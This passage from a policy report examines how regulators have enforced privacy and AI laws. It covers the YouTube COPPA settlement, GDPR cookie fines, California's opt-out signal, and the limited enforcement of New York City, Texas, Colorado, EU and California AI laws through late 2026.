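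The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it now thought the case had unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman (2026), *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). According to Hogan Lovells, the order had banned Rytr from offering a tool that wrote customer reviews. It did not involve model deletion, which would be harder to undo because a later commission cannot restore a deleted model.

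Regulators and plaintiffs elsewhere still seek the deletion of AI models. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely users of the Korean app Kakao Pay were to have too little money in their accounts. Kakao Pay had given Alipay the data of about 40 million people without their consent.

The *New York Times* has asked a US court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. The court's power to do so would be less doubtful than the FTC's, because copyright law expressly lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, but it is unclear whether a model counts as a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photos used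 to train it. Neither court ordered a model to be deleted.

### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many kinds of task) restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can do this where "necessary and appropriate", and may first discuss other measures with the company and make the company's promises binding. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For other AI systems, national authorities can order a withdrawal or recall.

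Unlike deletion, withdrawal lets a company keep the model, use it outside the EU and perhaps return it to the European market after fixing the problem. The grounds also differ, since the Commission would be responding to a breach of the Act or a serious risk, whether or not the training data was lawful. Withdrawing a popular model could still cost a company more than deleting a minor one, so the company would have good reason to challenge the order as disproportionate.

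European data protection authorities may have the stronger power to order deletion. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that if a company develops a model with unlawfully processed personal data, an authority can order it to erase the data or even the model. The authority has to consider whether an order is proportionate, and should first consider erasing only the unlawful part of the data. If the model is already trained, this raises the technical problem of removing some data without retraining from scratch.

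## Did the first cases change what other companies did?

A fine or a deletion order applies to one company, and most companies never hear from an enforcer. In June 2000, the 9,686 children in a research panel visited more than 11,000 .com sites, according to the FTC's *Protecting Children's Privacy Under COPPA* (2002). Over the next seven years, the agency brought twelve COPPA cases. If those cases did much good, it was mostly by changing what companies the FTC never charged did with children's data.

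A case may be said to have worked if the penalised company obeyed the law afterwards, if other companies changed their conduct because of the case (general deterrence), or if people's data became safer. The last is a separate test because a company can respond to a new law with better notices and otherwise carry on as before.

The penalised companies have a mixed record. Girlslife.com dropped the services that needed personal details. But in 2024 the government accused TikTok of breaking the order that Musical.ly had signed in 2019, and the FTC's case against Rite Aid included a claim that it had breached an order from 2010. These cases don't show that penalties fail, because companies under an order often have to report to the authority for years, which makes their later breaches more likely to be discovered than those of companies that aren't monitored.

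### When is it worth obeying?

The usual theory of deterrence treats compliance as a calculation. A company that cares only about money will obey a law if

*p* × *F* > *C*

where *p* is the chance, as the company sees it, that an enforcer will act, *F* is what a case would cost it in penalties, legal fees and lost reputation, and *C* is what it saves by not complying. Zeeks.com, a children's site in Oregon, expected COPPA to cost it about $200,000 a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A year later, kids' privacy rules still debated*. If a case would cost $10 million, a 2% chance of one is enough to justify that expense. If a case would cost $35,000, as the April 2001 settlements did, no probability is high enough.

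A first case can raise *p*, the expected chance of a penalty, by showing that the enforcer will act. But it can also lower *F*, the expected size of the penalty, as the April 2001 settlements did by showing site owners how far below the maximum the FTC would settle. Instead of choosing between full compliance and the risk of a penalty, Zeeks closed its chat rooms and email service and added more games, so it had less to comply with.

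*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) sorts firms by whether they know the law and whether they mean to follow it. Firms that break it through ignorance rather than calculation need clear guidance. Those that knowingly break it need large penalties and a credible threat, and a €1 million fine is not a credible threat to a firm with billions in profit. It quotes a warning from Black, a scholar of regulation: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option". It also mentions that, as an indirect effect, website publishers may avoid an advertising network that attracts public criticism.

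### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American employment discrimination law, which told them not to discriminate but said little about how to prevent it. Employers wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until people expected any law-abiding employer to have them. Judges then began to accept a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. Edelman called such law "endogenous" because the companies it regulates help to decide what it requires. In a 2011 study of about a thousand federal court opinions, she and her colleagues found that judges deferred to these measures more often as the decades passed.

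New technology laws seem likely to go through the same process, because their wording is often vague and there are few rulings. COPPA even encourages it through its "safe harbor" industry schemes. Early cases can strengthen the process if the enforcer accepts a posted policy as enough, or interrupt it, as France's highest administrative court did in 2020 when it refused to treat Google's pre-ticked box as consent.

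Even if nothing else changes at first, a rise in the number of privacy policies is useful because enforcers can hold companies to them. The FTC could sue Toysmart in 2000 only because the company had promised in writing never to share its customers' data.

### Children's websites in April 2001

In an early attempt to measure compliance with COPPA, FTC staff examined 144 commercial sites for children aged 12 and under between 3 and 17 April 2001. They compared the results with a similar survey from 1998, before the law. The percentages below for types of data and parents' involvement cover only sites that collected personal information, except the 1998 figure for parents' involvement, which covers all the sites surveyed.

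| | 1998 | April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites surveyed | 212 | 144 |
| Collected personal information | 89% | 72% |
| Collected a postal address | 49% | 14% |
| Collected a phone number | 24% | 9% |
| Had a privacy policy | 24% | 89% (of sites collecting data) |
| Notified parents or gave them some say | Under 10% | 47% |

Sites complied best with the duties that were easiest to see. Of the 92 that had a policy and said they collected data, 91% explained how they used it. But only 51% told parents they could review their child's data, 57% that they could have it deleted, and 41% that they could refuse further collection. Staff also checked the pages themselves and found some way of notifying parents or asking for consent on 47% of the sites that collected data. Another 18% collected so little that they may not have needed consent. The remaining 35% collected too much to qualify for an exception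 and had no visible way of asking for consent.

This fits Edelman's account fairly well, since 89% of the sites had a policy and at most 65% seemed to have dealt with consent. But the survey can't show what the first penalties achieved, because the FTC announced them on 19 April, two days after the fieldwork ended. When the fieldwork ended, companies had already seen the new rule, the warning emails of July 2000 and the Toysmart charge. Differences between the two surveys also make the trend look better than it was. Unlike the later survey, the earlier one included sites for teenagers up to 15 and counted details such as hobbies and income as personal information. Staff could see only public pages, so a site might have ignored its own policy without their knowing.

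The FTC published the survey results a year later, when it announced the Ohio Art case, and sent warning letters to more than 50 of the operators it had surveyed. It had meant the survey as a benchmark for later ones, but its 2007 report to Congress included no repeat survey to show whether the letters and penalties had worked.

### Children's apps in 2018

By the time researchers could test compliance automatically, children had moved from websites to phones. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 of the most popular free Android apps for children and recorded what data each app sent and to whom. They concluded that most of the apps might be violating COPPA, mainly because developers had included ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies. Much of this code had a setting for children's apps, which most developers left off or used incorrectly.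 In 19% of the apps, code collected identifiers or other personal data even though its supplier's terms prohibited using it in children's apps.

This was a poor result after eighteen years of enforcement, but it is weak evidence that the cases failed. Nobody had tested apps in the same way before, and compliance could have been even worse without the FTC. The automated test also found only possible violations, which a court might judge differently. The findings suggest that many developers needed guidance more than threats, because they did not control, and may not have understood, the code that sent the data.

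In 2019, Google banned targeted advertising in children's apps on its store. An app store operator can reach thousands of developers at once, which the FTC cannot do. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) summarises research which found that developers of children's apps then invested less in them and raised their prices.

### How did YouTube's settlement bind people who never signed it?

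In September 2019 Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million over the collection of children's data for personalised advertising. The FTC received $136 million and New York State $34 million. The consent order also changed the businesses of people who make videos for YouTube, although they were not parties to it and it did not bind them.

The FTC's chairman and one commissioner said in a statement that each YouTube channel is its own "website or online service", so a creator who makes children's videos is an operator under COPPA (Collins, *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*). Creators do not control what YouTube collects, but they can choose whether to allow targeted advertising, so the FTC regarded YouTube as collecting the data on their behalf. No judge has had to decide whether the FTC's interpretation is right.

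YouTube's settlement with the FTC required it to build a system for labelling children's videos and to tell channel owners about it. From January 2020 YouTube made creators label their videos or whole channels, and it used software to find videos they had failed to label. It turned off personalised advertising, comments, playlists and notifications on everything labelled as children's content, including old videos and channels outside the United States. The FTC warned that a creator could face a penalty of up to $42,530 for each mislabelled video.

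The labels also made it easier to prove what YouTube knew. Inside Privacy reported that in court, the FTC would have had to show, channel by channel, that YouTube knew the content was for children. Under the FTC's interpretation, a platform knows this once a creator labels a video as made for children, so the labels now settle the point in advance. They also shifted some of the legal risk to creators. According to Mondaq, the FTC alleged in its 2025 case against Disney that the company had failed to label children's videos correctly.

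### What happened to children's videos

Johnson and colleagues used the settlement as a natural experiment. They followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020 and compared those that made children's videos with those that did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. For example, if children's channels went from ten videos a month to nine while other channels went from ten to eleven, the estimated effect would be a loss of two videos a month. This assumes that children's channels would have grown like the rest without the settlement.

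The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that output fell by 18%. (The Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023) gives 13%, from an early draft.) The share of original content fell by 9%, manual captioning by 28% and views by 20%. The 2024 working paper adds that channels with a mixture of content released 16% fewer videos and moved towards videos for general audiences. Smaller channels cut back most. Creators had expected to lose income, and some who had tried turning off personalised advertising saw their ad prices fall by 60% to 90%.

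The design is strong because the change had a clear date and a comparison group. Another team also found a similar fall in output among 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries. But YouTube removed personalised advertising and personalised features together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The pandemic began weeks after the change and may have affected children's channels differently from others. If advertisers moved their money to the comparison channels, those channels would have grown because of the settlement, and the estimate would be too large. As the campaign group Fairplay noted, Google had also announced a $100 million fund for children's content, which could have kept output higher and made the estimate too small.

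The study measures videos and views, so it shows that the settlement changed what thousands of people did, but not how much privacy children gained. The evidence for a privacy gain is YouTube's decision to stop collecting the data. It is also doubtful whether the creators' response counts as general deterrence, because they cut back after YouTube changed its system, whether or not they had heard of the FTC. Deterrence in the strict sense would mean a rival video service changing its practices for fear of enforcement, and the study's design can't detect that.

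### Cookie banners and Google's fine

The most visible change under the GDPR, the spread of cookie banners, came before anyone had paid a fine. *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies* (2018), which covered 6,759 websites, found banners on 46.1% of them in January 2018 and on 62.1% once the regulation applied. The banners varied greatly in how much choice they offered. Companies changed their tracking less. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, cite studies in which 40% to 92% of websites, depending on the sample, set tracking cookies before visitors had agreed to them.

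The best estimate of the GDPR's effect on tracking comes from *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025), which compares EU and non-EU publishers over 32 months. The number of trackers, the pieces of code that record what visitors do, grew in both groups, but it grew 14.8% less among EU publishers, a difference of about four trackers per publisher. Trackers that collect and share identifying data accounted for 2.2 of the four, while advertising trackers fell only slightly. The estimate covers the effect of the whole regulation, including the possibility of a fine, and the first cases may have contributed little to that effect.

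Miller also saw the number of trackers fall after the CNIL fined Google in January 2019, and then rise again, but doesn't say by how much. The fine may have briefly scared other companies, or Google may have changed its own code, which would lower the count without any other company reacting because Google supplies many of the trackers on their sites. Advertisers also tend to spend less in January, which might lower the count.

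*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) includes a test of the same fine's effect, using 83 weeks of website usage data. Use of the affected sites had been falling since the GDPR took effect, and the fall was deepest seven to nine months in, when the CNIL fined Google. According to the paper, the effect of one fine cannot be separated from a trend that was already under way. Fewer visits to a website also would not show that the website had begun to obey the law.

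Other research adds little. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, studies of fines mostly compare their size between countries or try to predict it with machine learning. Johnson and colleagues discuss a study that found no effect of the GDPR on how much content websites published. They suspect the reason was low compliance, since European websites had made only modest and temporary adjustments. According to CNIL (2025), a convincing study would need a policy that has reached its full effect, a good comparison group and independent researchers. A comparison group is especially hard to find for a widely reported fine, because companies across Europe hear about it at about the same time.

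The campaign group noyb says its own study found that fines are among regulators' most effective tools. It also says that significant fines are extremely rare. noyb has an interest in this finding because it files complaints to obtain fines. However, after the CNIL later decided that refusing cookies must not take more clicks than accepting them, an academic writing for The Conversation looked at 50 well-known websites and found that most were still breaking the rules. But the three-month deadline for the companies in that case had not yet passed, and the French decision did not bind regulators elsewhere.

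Regulators seem to have had more success with the advertising industry's shared consent system. Aziz and Wilson cite two studies in which advertisers ignored refusals on over 70% of sampled sites by claiming a "legitimate interest" in the data. After regulators began scrutinising the practice, the industry's standards body removed that option from the next version of the system. As with YouTube, changing one set of rules that thousands of companies used was quicker than deterring each one individually.

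### Sephora and the opt-out signal

California has the longest series of repeated measurements. The CCPA lets people tell a company not to sell their data, and a browser can make the request for them by sending a signal called Global Privacy Control to every site they visit. California's regulators treat this signal as binding. An earlier one, Do Not Track, failed because companies had no duty to obey it.

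The cosmetics retailer Sephora was the first company to pay for ignoring the opt-out signal. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora let outside companies track its shoppers, down to the brand of eyeliner or the prenatal vitamins in their baskets, and received services in return. The state said this exchange was a sale under the CCPA, and that Sephora neither told customers about it nor acted on the signal. The state notified Sephora on 25 June 2021, Mondaq reported, but the company did not fix the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed. In August 2022 it paid $1.2 million. On the same day, the attorney general sent notices to other businesses that were ignoring the signal and reminded companies that the cure period would end on 1 January 2023.

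Researchers can check whether a site has registered the signal by reading its "privacy string", a short code that many sites use to record a visitor's choice.

| Date | Sites with a readable code | Share that registered the opt-out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Part of a sample of 464 | 12% | An earlier team |
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% | Hausladen and colleagues |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% | Hausladen and colleagues |
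| April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% | Hausladen and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 1,310 | 47% | Aziz and Wilson |

*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the middle three results as widespread disregard for Californians' rights. Still, the increase from 12% looks large, and it began in the month of the Sephora settlement. Part of the increase may come from the teams choosing their sites differently and reading different codes. The teams behind the first and last rows also relied on an older code that many sites no longer maintain.

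The law also changed in January 2023. The cure period ended, and sites that honoured the signal no longer had to display a "Do Not Sell" link, which gave companies another reason to adopt it. Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, visited the same 25,000 sites every month from November 2022 to November 2023. The number that honoured the signal rose. But 24% of the sites that had offered an opt-out link before the change offered no way to opt out after it, probably in part because the law's threshold had risen from data on 50,000 consumers to 100,000. The study began three months after the Sephora settlement, so it can't separate the effect of the settlement from that of the amendments either.

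After 2023 progress nearly stopped, although Colorado and Connecticut also brought cases over the signal and California's new privacy agency imposed fines. The small changes in the table may mean little. Hausladen and colleagues found that one publisher, Townsquare Media, opted visitors out on at least 75 sites in February 2024 and had stopped doing so by April. A change of that size can move the total by about two percentage points, more than the difference between December and April. They therefore advise regulators to focus on big publishers, which tend to use the same settings on all their sites.

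Registering an opt-out does not always stop a site from sending data to advertisers. Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 sites from California in late 2025, first without opting out and then using various opt-out methods. Among sites that used the industry's codes, between 54% and 60% loaded material from fewer advertisers after an opt-out, but almost none stopped loading it entirely. Only 5% to 7% stopped loading tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit. In the visits without an opt-out, 83% of advertisers never received one of the industry's codes, so they would have had no standard way of learning that somebody had opted out. Some of this could be legal, because a site may keep sending data to a company that has agreed by contract not to sell it or use it for its own purposes, and outsiders cannot see those contracts.

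A cruder test had similar results. In April, CalMatters (2026) reported on an audit of more than 7,000 popular sites by the firm webXray. Despite the signal, Google kept tracking visitors in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies serve operational purposes. Tim Libert, who runs webXray and used to work on Google's cookie policy, rejected Google's criticism. The audit relied heavily on cookies, which do not by themselves prove a sale of data, so the figures probably overstate the number of violations.

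There are a few signs that the first cases influenced other companies. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found that opt-out links became more common over time, though many were deficient, and that more sites showed them to visitors in states that did not require them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that every browser will have to offer the signal in California from 2027. Far more people may then send it, which would make ignoring it more profitable but also riskier.

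### Features that Illinois did not get

No systematic count of BIPA consent forms seems to exist. Employers keep the forms and fingerprint clocks in the workplace, where researchers can't survey them with a crawler as they can websites. Studies of New York City's law on automated hiring tools face a similar obstacle, because outsiders see only what employers choose to publish.

The rest of the evidence is a collection of examples. White Castle asked an employee for consent in 2018, after the rush of suits against employers had begun. The photo app Ever at first let only users in Illinois and a few other places with strict rules turn off face recognition. In 2018 Google withheld from Illinois and Texas a feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings, and Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois. In 2022 Meta turned off some of its camera effects in Illinois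 and Texas. Sony is the best example of general deterrence, because nobody had sued it over the dog.

The law does not ban any of these products, and a company could get written consent during set-up. But because a company would owe damages to each person, a small mistake in the form could cost more than the Illinois market was worth. Illinois residents kept their biometric data but went without the product, much as children lost the chat rooms at Zeeks.

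Other examples are harder to attribute to the first cases. Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide in November 2021, nine months after a judge approved its Illinois settlement, but public criticism of the technology had also grown and regulators elsewhere were taking an interest. The growing number of suits might mean that employers kept ignoring the law, but plaintiffs have five years to sue, so many of the later suits could concern employers that had already changed their forms.

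### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how well it can show that a case changed the conduct of companies outside it.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it ranks here | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YouTube channels after the 2019 settlement | Clear date, comparison group, similar result from another team | Pandemic; advertisers moving to other channels |
| 2 | California sites honouring the opt-out signal | Large rise, several independent counts | Law changed months later; different samples |
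| 3 | Features withheld in Illinois | Close link between the law and the decision, but only a few examples | Texas's law; public criticism |
| 4 | Trackers after Google's 2019 fine | Fall soon after the fine, but no published size | Google's own changes; seasonal advertising |
| 5 | Children's websites in 2001 | Detailed count, but fieldwork ended before the first penalties | The new rule itself; different samples |
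| 6 | Children's apps in 2018 | One snapshot with nothing earlier to compare it with | Compliance might have been worse without the cases |

Enforcers could produce better evidence than this at little cost. In 2002 the FTC had most of what it needed: a list of 144 sites, a questionnaire and warning letters. If it had sent letters to a random half of the sites in breach and checked all of those sites again six months later, the difference between the two halves would have shown the effect of the letters. The same method would work for the announcement of a first case, if the enforcer notified a random half of companies and left the rest to hear of it themselves.

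## Which AI laws have been enforced, and why have most not?

By early December 2026, few laws written for AI had led to a public penalty. Many were new. The median wait for a first action under the nine older laws was 11 months, and Texas's AI law had been in force for about that long. But New York City's law on hiring software was more than three years old, and the city had hardly enforced it.

| Law | Duties began | Known use by early December 2026 | Main obstacle |
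|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | July 2023 | Rare actions, no large penalty | Violations are hard to see |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | February 2025 | No confirmed fine | Narrow bans, new authorities |
| California training-data law | January 2026 | No known action | Company lawsuit, no penalty of its own |
| Texas AI law | January 2026 | No known suit | Proof of intent, 60-day cure period |
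| South Korea's AI law | January 2026 | No fines expected yet | Grace period |
| US Take It Down Act, duties of platforms | May 2026 | Warning letters | Very recent |
| Colorado AI law | Due January 2027 | Not yet possible | Postponed and rewritten |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Due December 2027 | Not yet possible | Postponed |

### Hiring software that applicants never see

New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

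An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with a low one as long as it publishes the results.

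The duties apply only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides a human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the employers with neither broke the law, did not use such software, or decided that they did not rely on it enough for the duties to apply.

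Applicants who get no notice also have no reason to suspect that software rejected them, and so no reason to complain. Yet the city relied mainly on complaints, and made them hard to file. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to send the complaint to the employer.

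DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. This shows that DCWP missed many possible violations, but not that half the companies broke the law, because the violations are unconfirmed and several may belong to one company. DCWP's staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

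The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University researchers and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. An employer that published nothing would not have been on those lists, so it ran less risk than one that published a flawed audit. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would buy one only if it saw at least about a 4% chance of paying that maximum. The city's approach probably gave employers without an audit a much lower chance than that.

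DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, closer review of audits and demonstrations of the software itself. DLA Piper expects more investigations and higher penalties as a result. But Timko and Schmidt note that DCWP refused to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Better complaint handling will achieve little if hardly anyone complains. To get around this, the auditors had suggested looking for users of hiring software in federal discrimination cases and FTC complaints. There seems to be no public record of a penalty since the audit.

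### Proof of intent and time to cure

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, reported that by 5 June nobody had sued under it and no company had paid a penalty. It seems nobody had sued by early December either.

The bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed a much broader bill in December 2024, with impact assessments and mandatory bias testing. After industry opposition and a change of administration in Washington, he replaced it in March 2025 with a short list of bans on intentionally harmful uses, such as building an AI system to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Norton Rose Fulbright puts the penalties at $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, and they can accumulate daily.

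The attorney general faces several obstacles to collecting any of that. According to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), the Act lets the office investigate a violation only after a consumer complains, although the office can use what it learns from investigations under other state laws. It must then give the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, the attorney general has to show intent, and evidence that a system treats one group worse than another is not enough alone. A company that follows the AI risk guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, or that finds the violation through its own testing, also starts with a legal presumption that it took reasonable care.

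The cure period explains only a little of the lack of public enforcement. A company that received a notice on the law's first day would have had until 2 March to fix the problem, and the attorney general could have sued the next day. Companies may still have fixed violations privately after receiving notices, as may have happened under California's privacy law. The requirement to prove intent looks like the greater obstacle, because developers rarely intend to discriminate, and those who do are unlikely to leave written evidence.

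Driscoll sees this restraint as a strength. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, particularly those that require bias testing or changes to truthful output. The Texas law requires neither, so it may outlast stricter laws elsewhere. But the features that protect it from a federal challenge also make it hard to use.

### Colorado starts again

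In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent these systems from discriminating. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and it never took effect.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's AI law, arguing that it would force developers to change their models' output to fit the state's preferred views. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. According to the National Law Review, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

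Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, agreed on 27 April. The state cannot investigate or penalise anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case is heard. xAI can make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. This gave xAI months of protection before any judge had considered its argument.

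On 14 May the governor signed a replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the high-risk category and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Companies must disclose and document their use of these tools, and people can have inaccurate data corrected. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's suit could delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* (2026) that the date still stood and that California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day. If Chung's order carries over to the new law, conduct in the first weeks of 2027 could still be safe from penalties.

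Weiser's office has drafted detailed rules for the new law. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until July, released draft rules in August, and held a comment period until at least 26 October. The office must adopt final rules before the law takes effect, which leaves companies little time to read them.

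Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the timetable on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. Weiser had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw answered that this statement was not binding and asked for a twelve-month delay or, failing that, a written policy giving companies a chance to fix violations. The objection has some force, because Weiser's successor could take a different view. But the statement makes it unlikely that a company would face a case over an honest mistake made in January 2027.

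Colorado's draft rules would make it easier for the state to prove a case. They presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut this, for example by showing that its staff independently reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption mistakes correlation for causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That criticism is fair, but the draft would make companies produce evidence that their software did not matter enough to be covered, which employers can quietly decide for themselves under New York City's rule.

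Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and individuals cannot sue under it, according to EPIC. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, reports that a court may reduce a penalty if a company fixed the violation within 60 days of written notice, but the attorney general can sometimes seek penalties without giving the company time to fix the violation.

### Fines that no European authority has announced

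The EU has also postponed the AI Act's main requirements, which cover high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. They were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards that companies would need to comply were not ready.

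Several websites nevertheless describe fines under the AI Act in early 2026, but neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced one. The timetable is another reason for doubt. The high-risk duties had not begun, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so any earlier fine would almost certainly have been for one of the practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. National authorities have been able to penalise those practices since August 2025. Such a fine would have been major news, and the authority would have had every reason to publicise it. Some member states were also late in naming the authorities that would impose these fines, a problem the Portuguese hospital raised when it contested its GDPR fine.

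South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the first fines will probably matter more as a signal than as a cost.

### Suing before there is anything to enforce

xAI has also challenged a California law that is already in force. The law, passed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they trained their systems on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

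Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free speech rights or was otherwise unconstitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The duty to publish remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

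The main question in the appeal is how strictly judges should examine a law that makes a company disclose facts about its product. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, like advertising, and applied a less demanding test. California argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief the free speech group filed in the case, supports a relaxed standard for laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

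xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that revealing trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a secret it would have to publish. The statute lists 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected it. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The question goes to the weak point in California's position, since an argument that any useful fact about a product can be compelled has no obvious limit.

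Companies can apparently satisfy the law with very little detail. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users. xAI has posted a similar summary while fighting the law in court. An artist could not learn from either summary whether a model was trained on a particular drawing. California could argue that such summaries are inadequate, but the law contains no penalty of its own. A state legislative committee expected enforcement through the older Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to enforce it that way. While the appeal is undecided, the department has little reason to start a case over how much detail is enough.

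xAI brought a third suit in July 2026, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photos. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt and dislikes both the tools and their makers, thinks the ban so badly drafted that it is clearly unconstitutional. By suing in three states, xAI has become something like the repeat player in Galanter's account of litigation, with an interest in the rule as well as the result. Its record so far is mixed. Colorado agreed to a pause, but in California, the one case where a judge has considered its free speech argument, the company lost the first round.

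### Cases under older laws

Enforcers now usually act against AI companies under laws that don't mention AI. In October 2026, for example, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

The ban on deceptive practices in such laws has several advantages for an enforcer. It is already in force, so no company can ask a court to delay its start. Judges have interpreted it for decades. The evidence is often public too, since the enforcer can compare a company's advertising with what its product does, without access to the model or its training data. Some states have also passed chatbot laws. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. California's took effect in January 2026 and lets injured users sue. But the largest state cases over chatbots still rest on the older statutes.

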